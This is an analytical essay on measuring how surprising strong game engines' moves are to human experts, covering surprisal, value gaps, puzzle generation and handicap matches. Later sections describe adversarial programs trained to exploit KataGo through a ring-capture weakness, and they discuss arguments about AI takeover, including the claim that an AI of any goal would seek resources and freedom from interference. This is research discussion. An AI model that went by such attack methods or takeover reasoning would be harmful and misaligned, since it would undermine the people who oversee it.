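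Accuracy varied greatly between the 14 decisions. On four of them, at least 75% of the people who received no explanations predicted correctly. When the program chose an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones, every group scored at or below the 25% expected from guessing. On another decision, 77% were wrong, and many expected the program to attack a tank that was weak or was threatening its allies. Scores below chance suggest that participants shared a mistaken idea of the program's goals rather than guessing. The overall average would have hidden this, so a study of chess experts should also report its results by type of position.

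Some participants saw where the program's attention fell, some saw the future points it expected from each choice, some saw both, and some saw neither. Those who saw both described the program's strategy significantly better at the end than those who saw neither. But at three of the decisions they predicted its choice least accurately, apparently because they tried to use too much information. Asking people to explain a program's strategy therefore can't replace asking them to predict its next action. No group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions, though that was little time to learn.

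In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), people watched clips of a program playing the strategy game StarCraft II and then answered a similar question, "What will the agent do next?" Both studies aimed to test explanations, not to measure surprise. Anderson and colleagues recorded only one predicted target per person, so their results don't show whether a participant gave the program's choice a 30% chance or a 1% chance.

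### Telling engine moves from human ones

Other experiments ask players to judge, after seeing the moves, whether a person or an engine made them. Eisma and colleagues had 24 players each play eight blitz games against hidden opponents. The experimenter entered every reply after about ten seconds so that players could not identify the engines by their speed.

| Opponent | Games in which players judged it an engine |
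|---|---|
| Stockfish at full strength | 36 of 48 |
| Stockfish weakened to level 4 of 20 | 30 of 48 |
| Maia | 15 of 48 |
| Human | 14 of 48 |

The players could have recognised full-strength Stockfish simply because it beat them. Their average rating was 1564, while the human opponent was rated 1136 and Maia imitated players rated about 1100. Eisma and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate style from strength.

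They also asked the players to think aloud, and counted words such as "strange", "unexpected" and "bizarre". Players used these words most often against the weakened Stockfish, which sometimes plays a bad move on purpose. Games against the full-strength version were shorter, so players had less to remark on, but spoken surprise clearly does not simply increase with an opponent's strength.

Detection is much harder when an engine supplies only a few of the moves. The grandmaster and economist David Smerdon, who supervised von Hippel's research, ran a tournament in which some players received Stockfish's suggestions at critical moments. Players could later accuse opponents, gaining a point if right and losing one if wrong. Pedro Pinhata reports in *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals* that 69% of the accusations were correct. Smerdon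 compares this with 50% for guessing, which is the right comparison only if half of the opponents were cheating.

The seven-game survey used games from this tournament. More than 4,000 participants with verified ratings judged correctly about 54% of the time, and those with over ten years' experience did so 58% of the time. In the tournament, the number of engine moves a player made did not affect whether the opponent suspected them. The best predictor of an accusation was how many blunders the accuser had made. Opinions collected after a game may therefore reflect the expert's own play as much as the opponent's.

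Even perfect detection would not measure surprise. Suppose an expert gives a move a 70% chance if the engine is playing and 2% if a human is. When the move appears, he will be fairly sure the engine made it, but its surprisal under his engine forecast is only 0.5 bits. Detection studies include cases with no engine, a precaution worth copying. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) describes a test in which some game segments are between two humans and participants can answer "Neither".

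### Experts compared with human-move models

Experts and human-move models have different weaknesses, so a study that can afford both should use both.

| | Experts | Human-move model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 280 positions | About 23 hours of skilled work | A few minutes of computing at most |
| Coverage | A handful of moves in a few hundred positions | Every legal move in any number of positions |
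| Small probabilities | Rough below about 1% | Exact in appearance, but hard to check for strong moves |
| Knowledge of the engine | Can use what they know of its style | None, if trained only on human games |
| Surprise in the past | Cannot forget what they have learned since | Can learn only from games before a chosen date |
| What it can show | How well people predict this engine | How unusual its moves are as human play |

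The researcher could run the model on the same 280 positions and compare its surprisals with those from the experts' human column. If the two sets agree, the model is a reasonable substitute for the human column across 100,000 other positions. The experts' engine column then shows how much knowing the engine helps them predict its moves. If surprisals from that column average one bit lower on the engine's moves than the model's, the model's surprisals overstate by about one bit how unpredictable the engine is to people who know it. This correction would apply only to positions like those in the sample, and the researcher would need new forecasts for a new engine.

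## Telling surprising good moves from surprising bad ones

Surprisal cannot distinguish a brilliant move from a blunder, however carefully experts make their forecasts. Suppose the 1% move in the four-move position sacrifices a rook. The move is brilliant if it forces checkmate and a blunder if the opponent can safely take the rook. Its surprisal is 6.64 bits either way, because the expert made the forecast before anyone knew whether the sacrifice worked. Researchers therefore also need to measure how good the move was.

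### What a surprising choice implies about a move's value

As the first section explained, an unlikely move by Deep Blue raises your estimate of the move's value, while the same move by RandomBlue does not. Deep Blue must have rated the move above all the others. You may have overrated your favourite, but you are unlikely to have overrated all the others, so the move is probably better than you thought.

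A simple model shows how far your estimate should shift. Suppose you think the rook sacrifice is one pawn worse than your favourite move, and your uncertainty about that difference is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.43 pawns. Then there is a 1% chance that the sacrifice is better. A perfect player choosing between the two moves sacrifices the rook only in those cases, where the sacrifice is better by 0.15 pawns on average. If you see a perfect player choose it, your estimate of the difference should therefore move from −1 to +0.15 pawns, so you should expect the sacrifice to be only slightly better than your favourite.

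Now suppose you aren't sure whether the player is perfect or picks one of the four moves at random. A random player would make the sacrifice 25% of the time, and a perfect player 1%.

| Confidence beforehand that the player is perfect | Confidence after the sacrifice | Expected difference from your favourite (pawns) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | −0.96 |
| 90% | 26% | −0.70 |
| 99% | 80% | −0.09 |
| 99.9% | 98% | +0.12 |

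You would need to be about 99.4% sure of the player's skill beforehand to expect the sacrifice to be an improvement. If the alternative were a mediocre player who makes such a sacrifice 5% of the time, 97% would be enough. That confidence has to come from something other than the move, such as the player's past results, because it would be circular to infer that the move is good from the player's strength and then use the move to prove that strength. Even strong past results can mislead in a particular position, since superhuman Go programs lose to some odd strategies.

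### Measuring the value gap

The value gap avoids this circularity by using a separate judge. It is

V(move played) − V(move experts expected),

where V is the evaluation of an independent strong engine and the expected move is the one to which experts gave the highest probability. If the judge values the rook sacrifice at +1.50 and the experts' favourite at +0.30, the gap is +1.20 pawns. When experts are split between several moves, the researcher can subtract the average value of all the moves, weighted by the experts' probabilities.

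The engine that played the move is poorly suited to evaluating it. It chose the move because its own search rated it highest, so by its own evaluation the gap would almost never be negative. A different program should evaluate the move, preferably one trained on different games, and it should search for much longer. Extra search can make up for a large difference in strength. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) measured one network's rating at about 2,460 with 100 searches per move and 3,250 with 100,000.

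If the engine being tested is the strongest available, the researcher can have several engines play on from the position after each move. With 100 games from each position, the difference in average score has a standard error of at most 0.07 points per game, so this method detects only large differences. In chess positions with seven or fewer pieces, databases called tablebases give the exact result.

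The judge should also search both moves equally. A tree search spends most of its time on the moves it rates highly, so its evaluations of the others are rough. The researcher can avoid this by playing each move on the board and searching the two resulting positions for the same number of steps.

A gap in pawns also means different things in different positions. An extra 1.2 pawns matters a great deal in an equal game and very little when one side is a queen ahead. Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models*, convert a value of c centipawns into a winning chance between −1 and 1:

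w = 2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × c)) − 1.

On this scale, the gap between +0.30 and +1.50 is 0.21, while the gap between +7.80 and +9.00 is only 0.04.

The value gap can miss mistakes that the engine and the experts share. If the engine plays the experts' favourite move and that move loses a piece, the gap is still zero. Researchers should therefore also record how much worse the engine's move was than the judge's best move.

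### Six combinations of surprise and value

Some surprising moves are much better than anything an expert would consider. Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, describe one from a puzzle their program composed. White's only winning move is a rook check that leaves both rooks undefended. After Black takes one, White quietly moves the queen to the corner and lets Black take the other. The queen and bishop then win by themselves.

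The table lists this move with five others. Only move 37 has a published forecast, so the levels of surprise in the other cells are assumptions.

| | Clearly worse than expected move | About equal | Clearly better than expected move |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low surprise** | A natural capture, forecast at 30%, that loses to a reply several moves later | An obvious recapture | The experts' second choice, forecast at 30%, when it is half a pawn better than their first |
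| **High surprise** | A bad move that a weakened version of Stockfish plays on purpose | AlphaGo's move 37, if experts expected one of the moves that modern engines rate about as highly | The rook check in the puzzle |

To compare whole games, a researcher could average the value gaps of all moves with a surprisal above 6 bits. The average should be clearly negative for a sampled player, because most moves that experts think very unlikely are blunders. A positive average for an engine would mean its surprising moves tend to be better than the ones experts expected. An average near zero could mean brilliant moves and blunders cancel out, or that the engine chose unusual moves that were as good as the expected ones, so the researcher should also report the spread.

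### Surprise from indifference

Some programs are designed only to maximise their chance of winning, so when several moves all win, they don't favour the one a person would choose. Suppose White can force checkmate in two moves, and a quiet rook move also wins but takes 40 moves. An expert gives the checkmate a probability of 98%, the rook move 0.5% and a third move 1.5%. If the program plays the rook move, the move's surprisal is 7.6 bits and its excess surprisal is about 7.5 bits.

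Excess surprisal removed the twenty-move position, but it does not remove this case, because the expert strongly prefers a quick win and the program does not. The value gap does identify this case if the researcher measures the gap in winning chances, because both moves win and the gap is zero.

Programmers can make an engine prefer faster wins, as people do. Many of the games in Braun's training runs were approaching the limit of 250 half-moves, so he made the search multiply values by 0.99 for every half-move before the result. The checkmate in two is then worth 0.97 and the 40-move win 0.45. Braun did not establish whether this discount helped on its own.

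In Go, the same problem appears when a program that is far ahead gives away points. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes how KataGo counteracts it. A win is worth +1 to the program and a loss −1, and KataGo adds a smaller term for the final margin x:

c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b).

Here x₀ is the margin the network predicts at the start of the search, b is the width of the board, and c was 0.5 at first and 0.4 after two days of training. If the network predicts that KataGo will win by 20 points on a full-size board, a move that reduces the margin to 10 lowers this term by 0.12. If we ignore uncertainty about the score, KataGo would make that move only if it raised the chance of winning by about 6 percentage points. A program without this term would make the move for any increase in that chance.

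People care about margins but don't always maximise them. Wu notes that strong players of many strategy games prefer simple moves when they are winning and complicated ones when they are losing. An expert may therefore expect a safe move that gives up a few points.

The researcher can find out how much of an engine's surprise comes from arbitrary choices between winning moves by separately counting the positions in which the judge gives both the played and the expected move a winning chance above, say, 0.95. The researcher can also rerun the engine with different random settings. If its choice keeps changing among moves of equal value, the choice was arbitrary.

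### Moves that people call brilliant

People who annotate chess games mark brilliant moves with two exclamation marks, and researchers can try to predict these human judgements. Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, collected 8,574 games from the 624 most popular annotated studies on Lichess. Users had marked 820 moves as brilliant. For each move, they searched from the position before it with two engines: Leela, which is far stronger than any person, and a version of Maia with a rating of about 1900. They ran each engine's search at five sizes, from 10 to 100,000 positions, and trained a neural network on the engines' evaluations and the shapes of the search trees.

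With brilliant and other moves weighted equally, the network classified 79% correctly. A simpler model that used only Leela's winning chances before and after the move, from the largest search, classified 61% correctly, so a move's strength alone is a poor guide to whether it is brilliant. Brilliant moves tended to have low winning chances in the 10-position searches and high ones in the larger searches.

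Zaidi and Guerzhoy then set the winning chance that Maia, the weaker engine, gave after the move to −1, a certain loss, and left everything else unchanged, including the strong engine's rating. The network's brilliance score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.026 on average. This fits the idea that a brilliant move is both strong and hard to see, but the effect is small for such an extreme change. Zaidi and Guerzhoy had also used −1 as a filler value when a search tree did not contain the move, so the network may have learned to associate −1 with moves the search did not consider instead of losing moves.

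The 79% would also be less impressive in ordinary games. The network recognised 71% of brilliant moves and wrongly flagged 15% of the rest. If one move in 100 were brilliant, fewer than 5% of the moves it flagged would be brilliant. The labels come from anonymous users, and Zaidi and Guerzhoy warn that experts may judge brilliance differently.

### Puzzles that need a deep search

Feng and colleagues used a similar contrast to generate puzzles. They wanted winning moves that look wrong at first, so they compared an engine's shallow search, as a stand-in for intuition, with its deep search. After trying several combinations of search statistics, they chose a score that Selkee and colleagues write as

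r = 0.8 × d/50 − 0.1 × v/9.

Here d is the depth at which Stockfish first finds the best move, up to 50, and v is the value of the captured piece, if any, with a queen worth 9. The score is lower for captures because people look at them early. A position counts as counter-intuitive if r exceeds 0.1, which means Stockfish must first find the move at depth 7 or more if it captures nothing, and at depth 13 or more if it captures a queen.

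Each puzzle must also have a unique solution, meaning that the best move's winning chance exceeds the second best's by at least 0.5. For example, the best move could leave White three pawns ahead while every alternative leaves the game level. This requirement is close to a minimum value gap, and it rules out surprise from indifference because the alternatives don't win equally well.

Training can improve one requirement at the expense of the other. Selkee and colleagues used rewards to train a puzzle generator further in two runs. In one, the share of positions with a unique solution fell from 44% to 38%, while the share that were counter-intuitive rose from 0.9% to 2.2%. In the other, the share with a unique solution rose to 66% and the counter-intuitive share fell to 0.4%.

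Feng and colleagues chose the weights in the score using 84 hand-picked positions and tested them on 41 more. Average precision, which is 1 if a score ranks all the counter-intuitive positions above all the rest, was 0.74 on the test positions, compared with 0.38 for uniqueness alone. They picked this version of the score because it did best on the same 41 positions, so 0.74 is probably a little too high.

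After their generator learned from about 4.4 million Lichess puzzles, 0.22% of its positions met both requirements. Reinforcement learning that rewarded it for such positions raised this to 2.5%. Eight players with Lichess ratings of 2000 to 2400 then rated ten puzzles from each of four sources on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Source | Counter-intuitive | Creative | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess books | 2.05 | 2.39 | 2.60 |
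| Lichess | 1.70 | 1.70 | 2.41 |
| Generator, selected automatically | 1.98 | 2.10 | 2.59 |
| Generated puzzles selected by people | 2.12 | 2.48 | 2.39 |

The standard deviations for counter-intuitiveness are about 0.2, so the last group's lead over the book puzzles is negligible. Experienced players had also picked that group from the highest-scoring candidates, so its ratings partly reflect those players' taste. The same applies to the praise in *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (2025), where three well-known chess experts reviewed a booklet of selected puzzles.

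The ratings do not show that a higher score means more surprise for people. Every puzzle in the study had already passed the counter-intuitiveness test, and the raters saw no low-scoring puzzles for comparison. A failure in training provides stronger evidence on this point. The generator sometimes produced positions in which the defender could give a series of pointless checks, which made the position harder for the engine and raised the score without making the solution more creative.

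### Positions where KataGo's search overturns its first guess

KataGo uses surprise to select training positions. Before the search, its network gives each move m a probability p(m). The search then produces improved probabilities π(m), which the network learns to predict. The natural measure of how much π differs from p is the KL divergence, s = D(π‖p).

If the network's first guess for four moves is 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and the search changes these to 5%, 5%, 5% and 85%, then s is 5.1 bits. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) calls this disagreement the search gap and sets out to measure the divergence in the other direction.

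Policy-surprise weighting makes positions with a large s appear more often in training. A rule of this kind draws position i from N stored positions with probability

(1 − λ)/N + λ × sᵢ/Σs,

where λ is the share of draws that depends on surprise. In his chess program, Braun sets λ to 0.7 and caps the surprise of any position at 2.0. A position with ten times the average surprise then appears 7.3 times as often as it would if every position were equally likely.

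The search usually shifts probability to a move because it finds the move better than the network predicted, so s mostly picks out good surprises. But Braun warns that s can also reflect noise in the search or targets from an older network. KataGo deliberately adds noise to the network's initial move probabilities so that the search tries unusual moves, most of which are bad. Wu describes how KataGo removes the extra visits to those moves before training, which also stops them from inflating s.

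### Surprise to a weaker engine and surprise to people

When a weaker engine or a shorter search rejects a move that a stronger engine or a longer search prefers, seeing the move's merit takes calculation, so people may overlook it too. But experts can also expect a move that the weaker engine or shorter search rejects, or be surprised by one that it finds.

Even a shallow search examines every legal move, while a person considers only a few. A player may therefore overlook a simple retreat that an engine finds at depth 3, and Feng and colleagues' score would not count it as counter-intuitive. In the positions with pointless checks, the engine needs a deep search to deal with checks that a person can dismiss at a glance.

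A network that learned from self-play is an even less reliable stand-in. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo's network can compete with top professionals without any search. In *Interesting top policy move* (2020), KataGo's main developer, posting as lightvector, showed a striking wedge. Before searching, one such network gave it a probability of 43%, against 16% for its next choice. That wedge might astonish a player, but its surprisal for the network is only 1.2 bits.

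Feng and colleagues suggest using Maia in future work because it learned from human games, which should make it a better stand-in, at least for club players. Zaidi and Guerzhoy ran Maia with a search of up to 100,000 positions, but McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that even a small search made it worse at predicting human moves. The probabilities from Maia's network without search are therefore more useful for measuring human surprise.

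Search depth also has no fixed conversion into bits. A researcher could estimate one by taking the best move in each position from many expert games, grouping these moves by the depth at which an engine first finds them, and counting how often the experts played them. If experts played 50% of the moves found at depth 5 and 10% of those found at depth 20, the surprisals would be 1 and 3.3 bits. The comparison should use moves with similar value gaps, because people find a move that wins a queen more often than one that gains a slight advantage. If the frequencies hardly changed with depth, depth would be a poor predictor of what surprises experts.

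## Designing a test of the claim across levels of strength

Testing whether surprise grows with strength requires a series of players of increasing strength, because the programmers of a single surprising engine may just have given it an unusual style. The test plots both the uncertainty about the result and the average excess surprisal of each player's moves against the player's strength. If the claim is right, uncertainty about the result falls as players get stronger than the forecaster and their opponents, while the excess surprisal of their moves rises.

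### Plotting results and moves against strength

The Elo formula from the first section gives the expected shape of the first curve. If we ignore draws, the stronger player's expected score is their chance of winning, p, and the entropy of the result is p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p)).

| Rating gap | Stronger player's chance of winning | Entropy of the result (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
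| 400 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

Entropy can be low even when the player is likely to lose. The entropy is also 0.08 bits for a player rated 800 points below the opponent, because a near-certain loss is as predictable as a near-certain win. Frequent draws lower the entropy too. If two equal engines drew 96% of their games and each won 2%, it would be 0.28 bits. Researchers should therefore plot the forecast chance of winning next to the entropy.

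The formula also needs testing against real results. Ratings are calculated from game results, so it would be circular to use an engine's rating to predict the same games that produced it. The researcher should rate the players in games against one group of opponents, forecast their results against a second group, and evaluate those forecasts with the log score. Every player in the series should face the same second group.

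When excess surprisal is plotted against playing strength, only the player should change from one level to the next. If a human-move model such as Maia-3 makes the forecasts, its rating input should stay at, say, 2500. Raising that input along with the player's strength would mean using a different forecaster at each level. Human experts making forecasts should be told each player's rating. All the players should choose moves in the same positions. If they played their own games instead, stronger engines would reach won positions sooner, and arbitrary choices between winning moves would inflate their surprisal.

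KataGo is a convenient source of players because its developers have released networks from its whole training history, as *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* mentions. The researcher can build one series from successive networks and another by giving a single network increasing amounts of search. If both series produce the same curve of surprise against strength, strength is a better explanation than some peculiarity of one network. Engines weakened by making them play deliberate mistakes are unsuitable because the mistakes would cause much of the surprise.

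A human-move model can forecast enough positions for a researcher to detect small changes in surprisal. If the difference between two players' surprisals has a standard deviation of 3 bits, as assumed for the study of experts, 10,000 positions give a standard error of 0.03 bits. The researcher would have an 80% chance of detecting an average rise of 0.08 bits. With ten experts forecasting a total of 280 positions, the rise would have to be about 0.5 bits for the same chance of detection, so a study that uses experts should compare players far apart in strength.

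### Ordinary games are unpredictable too

Nobody can foresee the whole course of a chess game, even between club players. Monroe and colleagues report that Maia-3 matches 57.1% of human moves. If each prediction had an independent 57% chance of being right, the chance of predicting all 40 of one player's moves would be

0.57⁴⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 2 in ten billion. Real moves are not independent, and some games are much easier to predict than others, but the chance would still be tiny for a typical game. An even chance of predicting all 40 would require an accuracy of 98.3% per move.

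Likewise, a passenger who can guess each turn on the drive to the airport with 70% accuracy has about a 3% chance of guessing ten in a row, even with an ordinary driver. Predicting the outcome is easier because its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the routes that end at the airport, or of all the games that end in a win.

The claim is therefore meaningful only if each move by a strong player is harder to predict than a human player's. Human moves average about 2 bits of surprisal under a small version of Maia-3, so 40 moves total about 80 bits. If an engine's moves averaged 2.5 bits in the same positions, the total would be 100 bits. Both games would be practically impossible to predict in full, and only the 20-bit difference would be evidence for the claim.

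### Sampled players and weak players as controls

Each engine in the series should have as a control a player whose moves are sampled from the forecasts for that engine. This player's average excess surprisal should be zero, apart from chance, and its results show how much the forecaster has missed about which moves work.

Suppose an engine scores 0.99 per game against the chosen opponents and its sampled player scores 0.30. Turning the Elo formula round gives the rating gap that corresponds to a score s:

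D = 400 × log₁₀(s/(1 − s)).

The engine is 798 points above the opponents and the sampled player is 147 points below them, a difference of about 950 points. This difference should grow along the series if forecasters fall further behind as engines improve, and stay about the same or shrink if they can work out what the stronger engines will play.

This control needs separate forecasts for each engine. A human-move model makes the same forecast whichever engine is playing, so its sampled player would never change and the difference would grow automatically. Experts could not forecast every move of hundreds of games, but a small network trained to predict each engine's moves could stand in for them. The researcher would have to keep the network's size and the amount of training data the same for every engine.

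The series should also include players weaker than the forecaster, whose inconsistent moves can be hard to predict too. Surprisal might fall as players approach the forecaster's strength and rise again beyond it, giving a U-shaped curve. A straight line fitted to the whole series could then be flat even if the claim held for the stronger players.

### Whether surprise rises, levels off or falls

Yampolskiy's rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence, implies that every extra 100 rating points should add about the same number of bits. A simple example shows why the curve might level off instead. Suppose 10% of positions contain a strong move to which experts give a probability of 1%. Playing such a move produces 5.3 bits of excess surprisal, as in the four-move position. In all other cases, the engine chooses moves with the probabilities that experts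 expect. An engine that finds a fifth of these strong moves averages 0.11 bits of excess surprisal, and one that finds three fifths averages 0.32. The average reaches its maximum of 0.53 when an engine finds them all, so further improvement in the engine cannot raise it.

Surprise could also fall if engines converge on the best moves and experts find those moves too. Perfect play in noughts and crosses surprises nobody who knows the game. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* similarly argues that, because the physics of energy production is so constrained and well understood, a superintelligent system would probably build something that people had at least considered. But if people had given that design a 1% chance of working, its success could still be very surprising.

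| Prediction for players stronger than the forecaster | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Surprise keeps rising with strength | The curve is flat or falls among the strongest engines |
| Surprise rises and then levels off | The curve never rises, or it is as steep at the top as at the bottom |
| Surprise falls as play converges on moves that experts find | Stronger engines have higher excess surprisal, even where one move is clearly best |

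The prediction that the curve levels off is the hardest to refute, because a researcher could look at the data before deciding where it levels off. A fair test would fix the comparison in advance. For example, the researcher might predict that surprisal will rise between 2800 and 3200, and will rise less than half as much between 3200 and 3600.

Surprisal could also fall because experts have learned from engines. To limit the effect of this change in the forecasters, the researcher should collect all the experts' forecasts at about the same time or use a single human-move model for the whole series.

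The total can also hide opposite trends in good and bad surprises. In the following example, every surprising move has an excess of 5.3 bits, and the other moves have an average excess of zero.

| Engine | Positions with a surprising strong move | Positions with a surprising mistake | Average excess surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 2% | 10% | 0.64 |
| Middle | 6% | 4% | 0.53 |
| Strongest | 9.5% | 0.5% | 0.53 |

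Total surprisal falls and then levels off, while surprising strong moves become almost five times as common. Yudkowsky's claim is about creative surprises, so the researcher should use the value gap to plot surprising strong moves and surprising mistakes separately.

### Handicap games

Superhuman engines win nearly all their even games against people, so those games are a poor test of outcome forecasts. Telling whether a 99% forecast should have been 99.9% would take hundreds of games, and few professionals would agree to play them. A handicap makes the result less certain. In chess, the stronger side can start without one of its pieces. In Go, the weaker player can place extra stones before the game or receive extra points at the end.

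In 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's leading Go player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap. He lost the first and won the next two, the last by 11.5 points. In an interview about the match with the game designer Frank Lantz, the Go teacher Nate Morse estimated that the two stones are worth about 18 points at the start of the game. He also said that another engine, FineArt, wins about 90% of its casual games against professionals at the same handicap.

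A forecaster who gave KataGo a 90% chance of winning each game would have put the probability of it losing at least two of the three at 2.8%. The three results would have had a total surprisal of 6.8 bits for this forecaster, compared with 3 bits for one who gave even odds each time. But the 90% figure comes from a different engine's games, played at one minute per move against professionals who were mostly weaker than Shin. The organisers had also turned down some of the features that help KataGo give a handicap. An outcome forecast based on the player's general reputation can be badly wrong when conditions like these change.

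Three games are far too few to estimate KataGo's true chance of winning, but the sponsors hope to repeat the match every year with different settings or handicaps. A researcher with more games could vary the points handicap until the engine won half the games. That break-even handicap would measure the difference in strength without requiring anyone to estimate a probability close to 100%. Forecasters could also give a probability at each handicap. If they correctly gave the engine a 90% chance of winning each game, it would usually win between 84 and 96 games out of 100.

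The surprisal curve should exclude moves from handicap games. Morse explains that KataGo's handicap mode was trained on games in which one copy searches more than the other. The copy with more search learns aggressive moves that would be too risky against an equal. An independent engine could mark such a move as inferior because the engine evaluates moves against strong replies, even if the move improves the program's chances against a person.

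Surprise can also affect the result. KataGo's third move in the first game was a strange approach to a corner. According to Morse, Shin took it as a sign that the program was playing to exploit him and became too defensive.

### When a poor player beats a superhuman engine

The Elo formula assumes that a single number describes each player's strength. Wang, Gleave and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that this assumption can fail. They trained a Go program, called an adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned from its own moves in games against that copy, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones as it began to win. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

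The adversary loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | Entropy of the result (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
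| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 0.18 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 0.68 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 0.86 |

KataGo gets stronger down the table, but the result gets harder to predict because extra search moves KataGo from almost certain defeat towards an even contest. The 72% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the exact entropy is uncertain, but KataGo was losing most of its games at a level of search far beyond any human player.

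A forecaster relying on ratings, which place all players on a single scale, would have expected KataGo to almost never lose to the adversary, because KataGo beats professionals and the adversary loses to amateurs. If the forecaster had given the adversary a one-in-a-million chance of winning each game, each of its wins would have had a surprisal of about 20 bits.

Practising against a frozen copy of an opponent gives a large advantage that people facing a new AI system might not have. The same adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman engines it hadn't trained against. But a Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and even won after giving it nine handicap stones.

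KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with such rings to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* For the other two, they trained KataGo against new adversaries over nine rounds and trained an engine with a different kind of neural network. Newly trained adversaries beat all of these engines. One won 56% of its games against KataGo's May 2024 network running 65,536 simulations per move. Another won 81% against the nine-round engine running 512 simulations per move, and was trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train that engine.

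By then, a forecaster could reasonably have expected a new adversary to beat the next version of KataGo too, without knowing how. One adversary won in an unfamiliar way, by getting KataGo to give up two stones in a position where the rule against repeating a board position then stopped KataGo from recapturing. But most of the reliable attacks that Tseng and colleagues found were variations on the ring, so the method was often partly predictable too.

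A test of outcome forecasts needs separate curves for ordinary opponents and for opponents who have had time to search for the engine's weaknesses. Even as an engine's wins against ordinary opponents become more predictable, its results against the others may be uncertain, or even predictable defeats.

### The dispute over falsifiability

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's book for predicting that advanced AI will defeat humanity without predicting anything that can be checked beforehand. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu co-founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about the systems that come before superintelligence, but they do not demand evidence from a superintelligent system that already exists.

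Mechanize Work mainly disputes the claim that training will give AI systems alien motives, not the claim that a strong player's moves are unpredictable. They wrote in November 2025 that millions of people used AI systems every day, in many situations not covered in training, and rarely if ever caught them plotting to kill everyone. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, replies that no known model could take over or survive without people, so none would gain by trying. That could explain the good behaviour, but it also means that good behaviour from such models cannot count against the theory, which was Mechanize Work's original complaint. To answer this complaint, defenders of the theory would have to say in advance which abilities should lead to which changes in behaviour.

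One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay objected to their insistence on empirical evidence. But Barnett and colleagues also discuss the theoretical case, which they argue relies on a poor analogy between evolution and the training of neural networks.

Another common reply is that an ending can be easier to predict than the steps before it. For example, nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is about one in a billion billion. This shows that such predictions are possible, but the theory also gives the atom a 50% chance of decaying within one minute and a 75% chance within two, which anyone with enough atoms can check. Critics make the same point about climate forecasts for 2100, which come with forecasts for 2040 and 2070.

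Someone who predicts that a strong chess engine will win can make other checkable predictions without predicting any individual move. An independent engine should usually rate the strong engine's position higher after 30 moves than after 15, and the strong engine should win less often as its handicap increases. Forecasters can give probabilities for both.

Evidence can favour one theory over another only where their predictions differ. If two people disagree only about what will happen more than ten years from now, nothing in the next ten years can show which of them is right. Whether surprise rises, levels off or falls as engines get stronger can be tested now, because the three predictions differ for engines that already exist. A rising curve would support Yudkowsky's claim about unpredictable moves in games, but it would not be evidence about the motives of AI systems.

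### When nobody knows the system's goal

Chess makes outcome forecasts unusually easy because everyone knows that the engine is trying to win, just as the passenger in *Belief in Intelligence* knows that his friend is driving to the airport. Suppose instead that the passenger thinks there is a 60% chance that his friend is driving to the airport and a 40% chance that he is going to the railway station. The driver either reaches his destination or gets lost.

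| Chance that the driver reaches his destination | Entropy if the passenger knows the destination (bits) | Entropy if he doesn't (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.49 |
| 91% | 0.44 | 1.32 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 1.04 |

A more skilful driver is less likely to get lost, but a passenger can't infer the destination from the driver's skill. Even with a perfect driver, the passenger still has 0.97 bits of uncertainty about where the car will end up. Similarly, not knowing a system's goal limits how well we can forecast the outcome, however capable the system becomes.

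Researchers could measure this effect in chess by giving a strong engine a randomly chosen goal, such as winning, drawing or exchanging queens before move 30. They would tell half of the forecasters the goal, and ask all of them for the probability of each result at the start and after 10 and 20 moves. The difference between the two groups' log scores would show how much of the engine's predictability depends on knowing its goal. If the difference shrank during the game, the forecasters who weren't told the goal would be inferring it from the engine's moves. Forecasters who guess the wrong goal may do worse than those who admit they don't know, as Anderson and colleagues' participants did on some of the strategy-game decisions.

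People who expect AI to defeat humanity reply that a forecaster doesn't need to know an AI's final goal, because many goals require the same means, such as resources and freedom from interference. The chess experiment could test this reply on a small scale. Pieces are useful for most goals in chess, so forecasters who don't know the engine's goal may still correctly predict that it won't give pieces away for nothing.

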